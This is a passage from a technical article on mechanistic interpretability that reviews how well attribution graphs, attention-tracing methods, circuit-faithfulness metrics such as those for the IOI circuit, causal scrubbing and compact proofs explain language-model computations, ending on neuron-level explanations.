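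A high score also doesn't mean that people understand the features. A path counts as explained if it runs through features, whatever they represent. Ameisen and colleagues studied twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", looking for a feature that made it write the word, but no single feature was active on all twelve. They also at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake only because they could check the feature against every two-digit addition, and hardly any other subject allows such a check.

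### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This is a judgement about how useful the graphs were, and it doesn't mean that the researchers had explained a quarter of the model or that a quarter of each graph was free of errors. The researchers call their published successes existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some cases, and accept that these successes are a biased sample.

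The team found features for planned words in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. Their failure to find them in the rest is hard to interpret. The model may have picked those rhymes without planning, or it may have planned with features that the transcoder missed, in which case the plan was in the error nodes.

By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The team found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented name, "Michael Batkin", which works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

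### Why the model looked there

A bigger gap arises because attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed. A graph shows what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the source position. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made the graph essentially useless.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", using the same ability that completes "Vela" with "Kost". The original graph contained a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, and little else of interest. It left out the match between the two uses of "Aunt", the step that makes the ability look intelligent. A graph with only that edge would score 1 for both replacement and completeness, because neither score counts fixed attention as an error.

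Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Before a head turns its scores into weights, its score for looking from position $q$ to position $k$ is

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE rewrites each stream as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying these sums out gives a separate contribution for every pair of features, one from each position. If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the head connects them with a weight of 1.5, the pair adds 9 to the score. Pairs that include an error remain unexplained.

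In the Sally example, the heads that carried the name responded both to the presence of a name at the earlier position and to its being the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by connecting first names with preceding titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." When the team steered against the aunt-and-uncle feature inside the relevant heads, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change about 3 to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads compensated when only a few stopped working.

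This is messier than the two-head version with made-up tokens, which matches words regardless of their meaning. But the parts are still simple. A head multiplies the strengths of features and adds up the results, which requires no further understanding of aunts.

The method also explained how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks some statements. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another when it didn't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the fruit's colour first and compare that with the question, but they found no clear sign of this. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

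The method was less successful on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Some heads attended to option B, 1945, because a "correct answer" feature was active on it. When the team moved this feature to another option, the model's answer changed to match. The feature seemed to become active on 1945 by combining information about that year with information from the question, but error nodes hid the details. The label "correct answer" assumes an ability to identify the right option, and the graph did not explain how simpler steps produce that ability.

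To identify which heads carried each edge, the team built the new graphs with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear and may be specific to one prompt. The team had also tried methods that kept transcoders, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. A head's attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare, so a full explanation would also have to cover the positions that received little weight.

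Other groups have replaced the attention layers too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a replacement layer with many more heads than the original, only a few of which are active on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so it resembles a feature. A team at Fudan University has combined such layers with transcoders for Qwen3 1.7B. Users can generate the resulting graphs in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* and see which pairs of features made a head attend to a position.

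*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the effect in attribution graphs took about a sixteenth as many connections between positions in the altered GPT-2 as in the ordinary one, and less than a third as many heads. The explanation is shorter, but it applies to the altered model. A general solution still seems some way off. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, offers another method because, it says, researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

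### Whether the model takes the same steps

The local replacement model matches the original on the prompt it was built for because the team added the errors back in, but it could still reach the same answer by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it responds to changes as the original does.

In the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "36+59=", one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. Features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 lead to features for sums ending in 5, and together the paths give 95. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in the original model, it answered 98, which keeps the approximate size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph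 had the two paths right but didn't predict every detail.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The team's method for changing features almost guarantees that a direct edge will have its predicted effect, because the edge and the experiment rely on the same fixed weights. The effects further along the path are a more meaningful test. The team also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, probably because the features captured only part of the mechanism.

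In a broader test, the team switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured in the original model. The team also made the same changes in the original 18-layer model and the local replacement and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer, especially in size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but they matched the direction of the original model's effects slightly less well and the size considerably less well.

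*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the training objective itself can lead to the wrong steps. It uses a two-layer network whose algorithm is known, because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network receives four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. The first layer computes

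$$\begin{aligned} e &= \max(0,\, a-b-1), & f &= \max(0,\, b-a-1),\\ g &= \max(0,\, c-d-1), & h &= \max(0,\, d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. $g$ and $h$ depend on the other pair in the same way. The second layer computes $\max(0,\, e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if the two values in each pair differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It learned eight features in the first layer. Four of them matched the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and these wrote the final answer directly. Its graph would therefore show a lookup table, even though the network combines two intermediate results.

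The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. The penalty on a feature depends roughly on the length of all its output directions joined into one vector. If a feature writes with length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so the penalty is about 3. Nine separate features with the same activation, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 9. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature produces the outputs of later layers than when separate features represent each step.

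The evidence from real models is less certain. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also led to different explanations of why Gemma 2 2B continues a passage from a common software licence with "sell". With separate transcoders, "sell" came partly from a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing such features changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph had no such feature, which made it look as if the model had only memorised the text. The researchers accept that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the cross-layer explanation could be right.

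This bias could make a model's parts look more mindless than they are, because a lookup table is about as mindless as a mechanism can be. If training favours graphs that look like lookup tables, a graph with only simple parts may partly reflect the penalty, and the model may be doing something more elaborate. The shorter paths that helped cross-layer transcoders get better replacement scores may also skip steps that the model takes. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in the Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

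### Removing the errors

Researchers can also test what error nodes do by removing them. Taking all of them out of a local replacement model and no longer fixing its attention patterns gives the full replacement model, which produced a different token from the original model on half of the test prompts.

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, had already tried something similar with SAEs. It divides the model's activations at each layer into SAE features and an error, then estimates how much each contributes to a task. One task was to choose the verb after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where it must agree with "girls". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance. Removing the errors in the residual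 stream severely disrupted the model.

In 2025, a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, repeated this experiment on Gemma 2 2B to find out why. Removing the errors in the residual stream again did far more damage than removing those in the MLP and attention outputs. The most important errors occurred at the last word before the verb, and the team suspected that these errors held unfinished steps of the computation. For example, several layers may each add part of a feature. The partial results would matter to later layers but might not resemble any feature in an SAE's dictionary.

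A critic suggested that the SAE's reconstruction alone may be so unlike a normal activation that later layers stop working properly. Adding the error back would then help just by making the activation normal again, even if the error contained nothing specific about the sentence.

One result counts against this. When the team took only the errors from a matching sentence with a different subject and inserted them into the original run, the model became more likely to choose the other verb form, so the errors must have carried some information about the sentence they came from. The critic agreed that this weakened the objection, but thought both explanations could be partly true. They also proposed testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. An effect from the nonlinear part alone would favour the less interesting explanation, while an effect from the linear part would mean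 the errors might contain small features spread over several dimensions, which an SAE gains little by learning.

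## How well published circuits pass their tests

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but researchers have also looked for circuits that carry out a task on every prompt of a certain kind. These circuits usually consist of whole attention heads, so they have no error nodes. Everything outside the circuit remains unexplained, as does anything researchers haven't worked out about how its parts work. To test a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the model and measure how well the circuit performs the task alone.

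### Three tests for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed three criteria for a good circuit. In what follows, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average score on the task, such as the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. $F(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated.

A circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. Researchers often express this as a fraction,

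$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.4/3, or 80%.

The fraction can exceed 100% because some parts of a model push against the right answer. If leaving out such a part raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/3, or 120%, which is as far from the model's behaviour as 80% is. Real scores can be much further from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 348% for a circuit that handles ambiguous sentences in a small Pythia model, and 7% for one that does so in a Gemma model.

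A circuit is complete if it contains every part that the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues test this by removing the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the full model. For every possible $K$ inside the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

should be small. Suppose a model has two identical copies of a mechanism, and either copy alone gives a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first copy is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that copy from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

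A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. For each part $v$, there should be some set $K$ whose removal makes $v$ matter, so that

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) \rvert$$

is large. In a circuit with both copies, removing a piece of one copy changes nothing while the other works. The piece still counts as relevant, because removing it after the other copy has gone lowers the score from 4 to 0.

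### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues applied these tests to a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification, or IOI. The team generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

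People solve the task by understanding who gave something to whom, but a much simpler procedure also works for these sentences, which is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record the first "John" at the word after it |
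| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 4 | Provide similar information by using the previous-token heads' notes |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, read this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Look at the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they look at |
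| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

(The "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, John.)

The team worked backwards from the output. To find the heads that affected it directly, they replaced one head's activity at a time with its activity on a sentence with three unrelated names. They kept the change from reaching the output through any other head. They then used this method, called path patching, to find which earlier heads affected those heads.

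The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", its position in the sentence, or both. To find out, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the replacements carried the right position but a different name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they carried the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model gave "John" a higher probability than the correct name. The heads therefore pass on both, but position matters more. This explains in some detail how the parts communicate, without assuming any understanding of gifts or recipients.

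The circuit also helped the team predict a failure. If the model discards names that occur twice, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

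With every head outside the circuit ablated, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's. Researchers usually quote this result as 87%, which is the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's, with no baseline subtracted. The test left the MLP layers intact, so the circuit that scored 87% consists of 26 heads and all of the model's MLPs.

### Heads that take over for other heads

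Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, the backup name movers, had started to copy the right name. The team added the eight most important of these to the circuit. Four closely resemble name movers, but two others normally attend equally to both names.

The two negative name movers also contributed to the compensation, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to them. These heads suppress names that the model already favours. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads respond by taking away 1, for a total of 2. Without the name movers, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so the total falls to 0, a drop of 2 instead of 3. The compensation in this example is a side effect of what the negative heads normally do, and the model doesn't need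 a mechanism for detecting that a part is missing.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair and have also found it outside the IOI task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated when the head was removed, but the removal still did noticeable damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over.

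Self-repair can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Its name movers were working, so it did not need the backups. But when the team removed the name movers from both the smaller circuit and the full model, only the full model could still do the task.

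The 26-head circuit passed this test and also did well when the team removed ten random sets of heads. The team then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible. These sets produced incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The smaller circuit did about equally badly. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not explain why these combinations mattered. So the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out and that nobody had described.

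### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including which kind of part to ablate and what to put in its place. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

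Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activity with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. When Miller and colleagues used the activity from a single such sentence instead, faithfulness was lower. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, faithfulness was much higher. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections and distinguished between positions in the sentence. That score is a problem because, of the versions they tried, this one is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

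A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores for their circuit.

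The circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. On some prompts, the score was in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points. A correct explanation of how the model chooses a name should work on nearly every prompt, not just on average, where errors can cancel out.

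Some of these disagreements arise because the ablations test different things. Replacing a head's activity with its average on similar sentences keeps the information those sentences share, including that a name should come next. Setting the activity to zero removes that shared information too. Testing with averages therefore requires a circuit to account only for how the model chooses between names, while testing with zeros also requires it to account for why the model produces a name at all.

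Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in tiny transformers whose algorithm they knew, because a compiler had written the weights from a short program. One connection carried only the position of each token. Replacing its activity with its activity on another prompt changed nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, but setting it to zero broke the network. Whether the correct circuit includes that connection therefore depends on the ablation method. Once they had matched the method to the question, all three search algorithms they tried found the circuit perfectly. This suggests that faithfulness scores aren't arbitrary, but they mean little unless the ablation method is reported too.

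### Formal tests on six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single percentage with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The independence test requires the model's performance without the circuit to be statistically unrelated to its normal performance. The minimality test requires that removing each of the circuit's connections does more damage than removing a random connection added to the circuit for comparison.

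A compiler wrote two of the six tested circuits, and researchers found the other four in trained transformers. Among those four, the induction circuit repeats earlier text, the docstring circuit fills in variable names in code documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
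|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The IOI and greater-than circuits, which failed every test, are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI circuit therefore seems to lack parts that the model uses and to include connections that it hardly needs.

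The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit whose score was always 1% below the model's would fail, although most people would call it an excellent approximation. An easier test compares a circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they do capture something real about where the task happens.

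Another of the easier tests, which checks whether removing the circuit damages the model, turned out to be unreliable. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed parts' activity with activity from altered prompts, removing the circuit for the IOI or greater-than task did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to show that the circuit is a good one.

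### Testing what the parts are supposed to compute

Faithfulness tests whether researchers have found the right parts, but not whether they are right about what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test both. Researchers write down what each part is supposed to compute, then swap in activity from other inputs wherever their explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

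In one example, a network receives three numbers and has to determine whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), replacing A's activity with its activity on (8, 0, 4) should work just as well, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activity can come from any input. The method makes all such swaps at once, working back from the output to the input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

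Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team thought some heads checked that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses matched, and another checked that none closed before it had opened. Explanations that specified how only one of these checks worked recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and one that specified both recovered 72%.

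The 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The transformer with the swapped activity had a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57. The percentage is high because its zero point is the loss with shuffled labels, which is very high for a model that is nearly always certain of its answers. The team still thought the explanation was meaningful, because a simple correction for overconfidence would probably have lowered the loss a great deal.

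The test of induction heads matters more here, because completing "Vela" with "Kost" was the clearest case of an ability broken down into mindless steps. In that invented network, a previous-token head and an induction head produce the completion by themselves. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the same explanation on a trained transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model's loss was normally 0.160 on text where repeating earlier words is often useful. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received activity from unrelated text. The two-head explanation recovered only 35% of that difference.

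The team then improved the explanation in stages.

| Explanation of the induction heads' input | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The current token and the previous-token head's note | 35% |
| Also the average effect of every first-layer head | 62% |
| Also matches on up to three tokens in a row | 76% |
| Also whatever four of the first-layer heads do | 91% |
| A simpler description of three of those heads | 86% |

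In the trained model, induction heads compare several tokens and use information from many first-layer heads. The simple account, in which they match one token, was therefore mostly wrong as a description of this model. The more complex process sounds no cleverer, so it gives no reason to suspect that some hidden part of the model understands the text.

The explanation in the fourth row scored best because it left four heads working normally without describing what they did. An explanation that described no parts would permit no swaps, so it would score 100%. The team preferred the last version, which scored lower but described three of these heads as if they always attended to the current token. Even that version mainly specified where information came from, not every calculation made with it.

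Variengien, who had helped to find the IOI circuit, later put it through the same test. With the MLPs left alone, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference, down from 87%. With stricter limits on how information could travel between the heads, it kept 22%. The standard deviations across prompts were larger than the averages. Part of the drop occurs because swapping activations is more destructive than replacing them with averages, and part because the test covers individual paths, so a head no longer benefits from routes the circuit leaves out. Variengien thinks the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths for describing the task, but that many other paths matter and nobody can describe them briefly.

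A high score under causal scrubbing doesn't prove an explanation correct either. Redwood Research points out that an explanation can look better than it is if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, and that the method can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every name in the test sentences were also the first capitalised word after a comma, the test couldn't show which of the two a head detected.

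Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, later wrote that these results had led the team to give up interpretability. Shlegeris thought that few others adopted the method partly because "it makes your explanations look bad", and that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well, but those networks are toys, so the two views are compatible. Shlegeris recommends judging research on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task. That is sensible for engineering, but a method can be useful without showing what a model's parts do.

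### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead judges an explanation by how much it reduces the computation needed to prove a model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input proves its accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. Researchers who understand how the model works should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less.

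Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head and no MLPs, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The order in which the numbers appear hardly matters.

There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. One shorter proof uses the model's structure and the fact that order hardly matters to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use what the team knew about how attention depends on a number's size.

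| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The explanation makes the proof far shorter but weakens the guarantee, because the proof must hold even in the worst case for anything it leaves out. In an ablation test, researchers replace the unexplained parts with typical values, and small errors tend to cancel. A proof must also cover the case where the errors all add up.

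Suppose a model scores the right answer 0.5 above the next best one, and the explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each adding or subtracting 0.01 from that lead. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, and the model will almost never make a mistake. But in the worst case the total is 1, enough to change the answer, so the proof can't guarantee that the model is right.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny models. The main pattern in the matrix that sets attention was about 620 times as strong as the next, so the explanation left out very little. But that matrix is a product of several others, and the team simplified each of these separately. When they assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short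 explanation of why such errors don't build up.

If they are right, researchers could understand every organised mechanism in a network and still be unable to prove that the disorganised remainder is harmless. A language model has a much larger remainder and many more layers through which errors could grow. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method's advantage as rewarding accuracy and simplicity together. An explanation can't do well merely by leaving most of the model as it was, because that would make the proof long.

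### Circuits in larger models

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand, and says that the largest models will need automated methods. These methods estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits on the same four tasks. Researchers had already closely studied two of them, IOI and arithmetic. The other two, multiple-choice questions and science questions from a school-level test, were included because nobody had studied them closely. The benchmark keeps some of its test data private, so researchers have to upload their circuits to have them scored and cannot adjust them to fit the test.

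*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an automated method to find out how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle the difference between living and non-living things. For each model, the researchers choose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The score is therefore partly a result of this selection and isn't independent evidence that the circuit is right. They also test circuits by running the model on an altered prompt and restoring the circuit's activity from a normal run. Miller and colleagues warn that this lets information in through connections outside the circuit, because the full model produced the restored activity.

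Circuits may also be specific to a kind of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find circuits for different versions of the IOI task in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. The circuit found on ordinary sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences, and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because it did poorly even on the sentences it came from, the result is better evidence that the method couldn't find a faithful circuit of that size than that the model uses a different mechanism for each version.

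Automated methods usually rely on faithfulness to decide which circuit is best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several such methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. In one setting, the pairs where this happened differed in performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

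### From a head's role to how it works

Even a perfect score on the IOI task would cover very little of what GPT-2 small does, because it would apply only to 15 templates and the choice between two names. The logit difference leaves out every other word, although the model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. The circuit also might not carry over to a slightly larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name.

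Even if the circuit were complete, its labels would still describe the jobs its parts do, and a part described by its job could still be a homunculus. For example, a "duplicate-token head" is a head that recognises repeated words. To discharge that recognition in Dennett's sense, researchers would have to show how the head does it, as they can show how the invented network matches the two occurrences of "Vela".

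Wang and colleagues came close to this for the name movers. They multiplied name vectors by these heads' weights and found that the result strongly favoured the same name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the copying can be seen in the weights. For the duplicate-token heads, they showed that these look back to earlier copies of a token even in random text, but they ran out of time to check how the weights produce the match. They also didn't work out what makes the S-inhibition heads look at the second "John", or how the induction heads produce information about position.

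None of these jobs seems to need intelligence. Matching two vectors would be enough to detect a repeated name, and it would be surprising if the heads did anything much more sophisticated. The circuit breaks what looked like a single ability to understand the sentence into narrow tasks done by separate components, as Dennett recommended, though the team explained only some of these components down to arithmetic.

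The MLPs remain the largest gap. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well when they removed any single MLP layer after the first, but could no longer do the task when they removed all eleven. Those layers contain more than 33,000 neurons, and the circuit doesn't explain what any of them contributes.

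## Explaining the network by its own neurons and weights

The MLP layers, which the name-choosing circuit leaves unexplained, already have parts of their own. Leaving out constants, the output of an MLP is exactly

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is that neuron's fixed output vector. The neurons add up to this output exactly, so an explanation built from them has none of a transcoder's reconstruction error. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries anyway, because each layer has thousands of neurons and most of them seemed impossible to understand.

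The number of neurons may be less of a problem than it looks. In November 2025, the non-profit lab Transluce traced circuits in a language model using neurons instead of learned features. A small set of neurons was enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons carried out the step from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) credits Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful. Such a circuit shows which neurons matter for a task, but someone still has to work out what each one does.

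### Why cat faces and cars share a neuron

Cammarata's essay argues that people can usually explain a network by its own neurons and weights. Cammarata used to accept the superposition hypothesis, which says that what activates a neuron reveals almost nothing about its purpose. In 2019 Cammarata helped find what became the standard example, a circuit in InceptionV1 where a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

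Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars detects a single feature, a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, making the network smaller did not lead it to combine unrelated things in one neuron. For example, a small version had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had neurons for particular kinds of car.

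Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more, related things as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last response looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier steps.

This is good evidence that researchers misread InceptionV1, but it is less clear how much easier it makes describing a neuron. Someone who labelled the neuron "iy" would wrongly expect it to ignore "do it yourself", so a description that predicts the neuron's behaviour has to list each of these offshoots. Knowing the history explains why they share a neuron but doesn't shorten the list.

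Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity in neurons. An MLP layer usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so if every neuron wrote its own concept to the stream, the directions of those concepts would have to overlap. Researchers would still have to separate them to find out what the stream contains at a given point.

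### Counting the jobs of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts "poles" instead of neurons. In models like this one, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}} \times u$$

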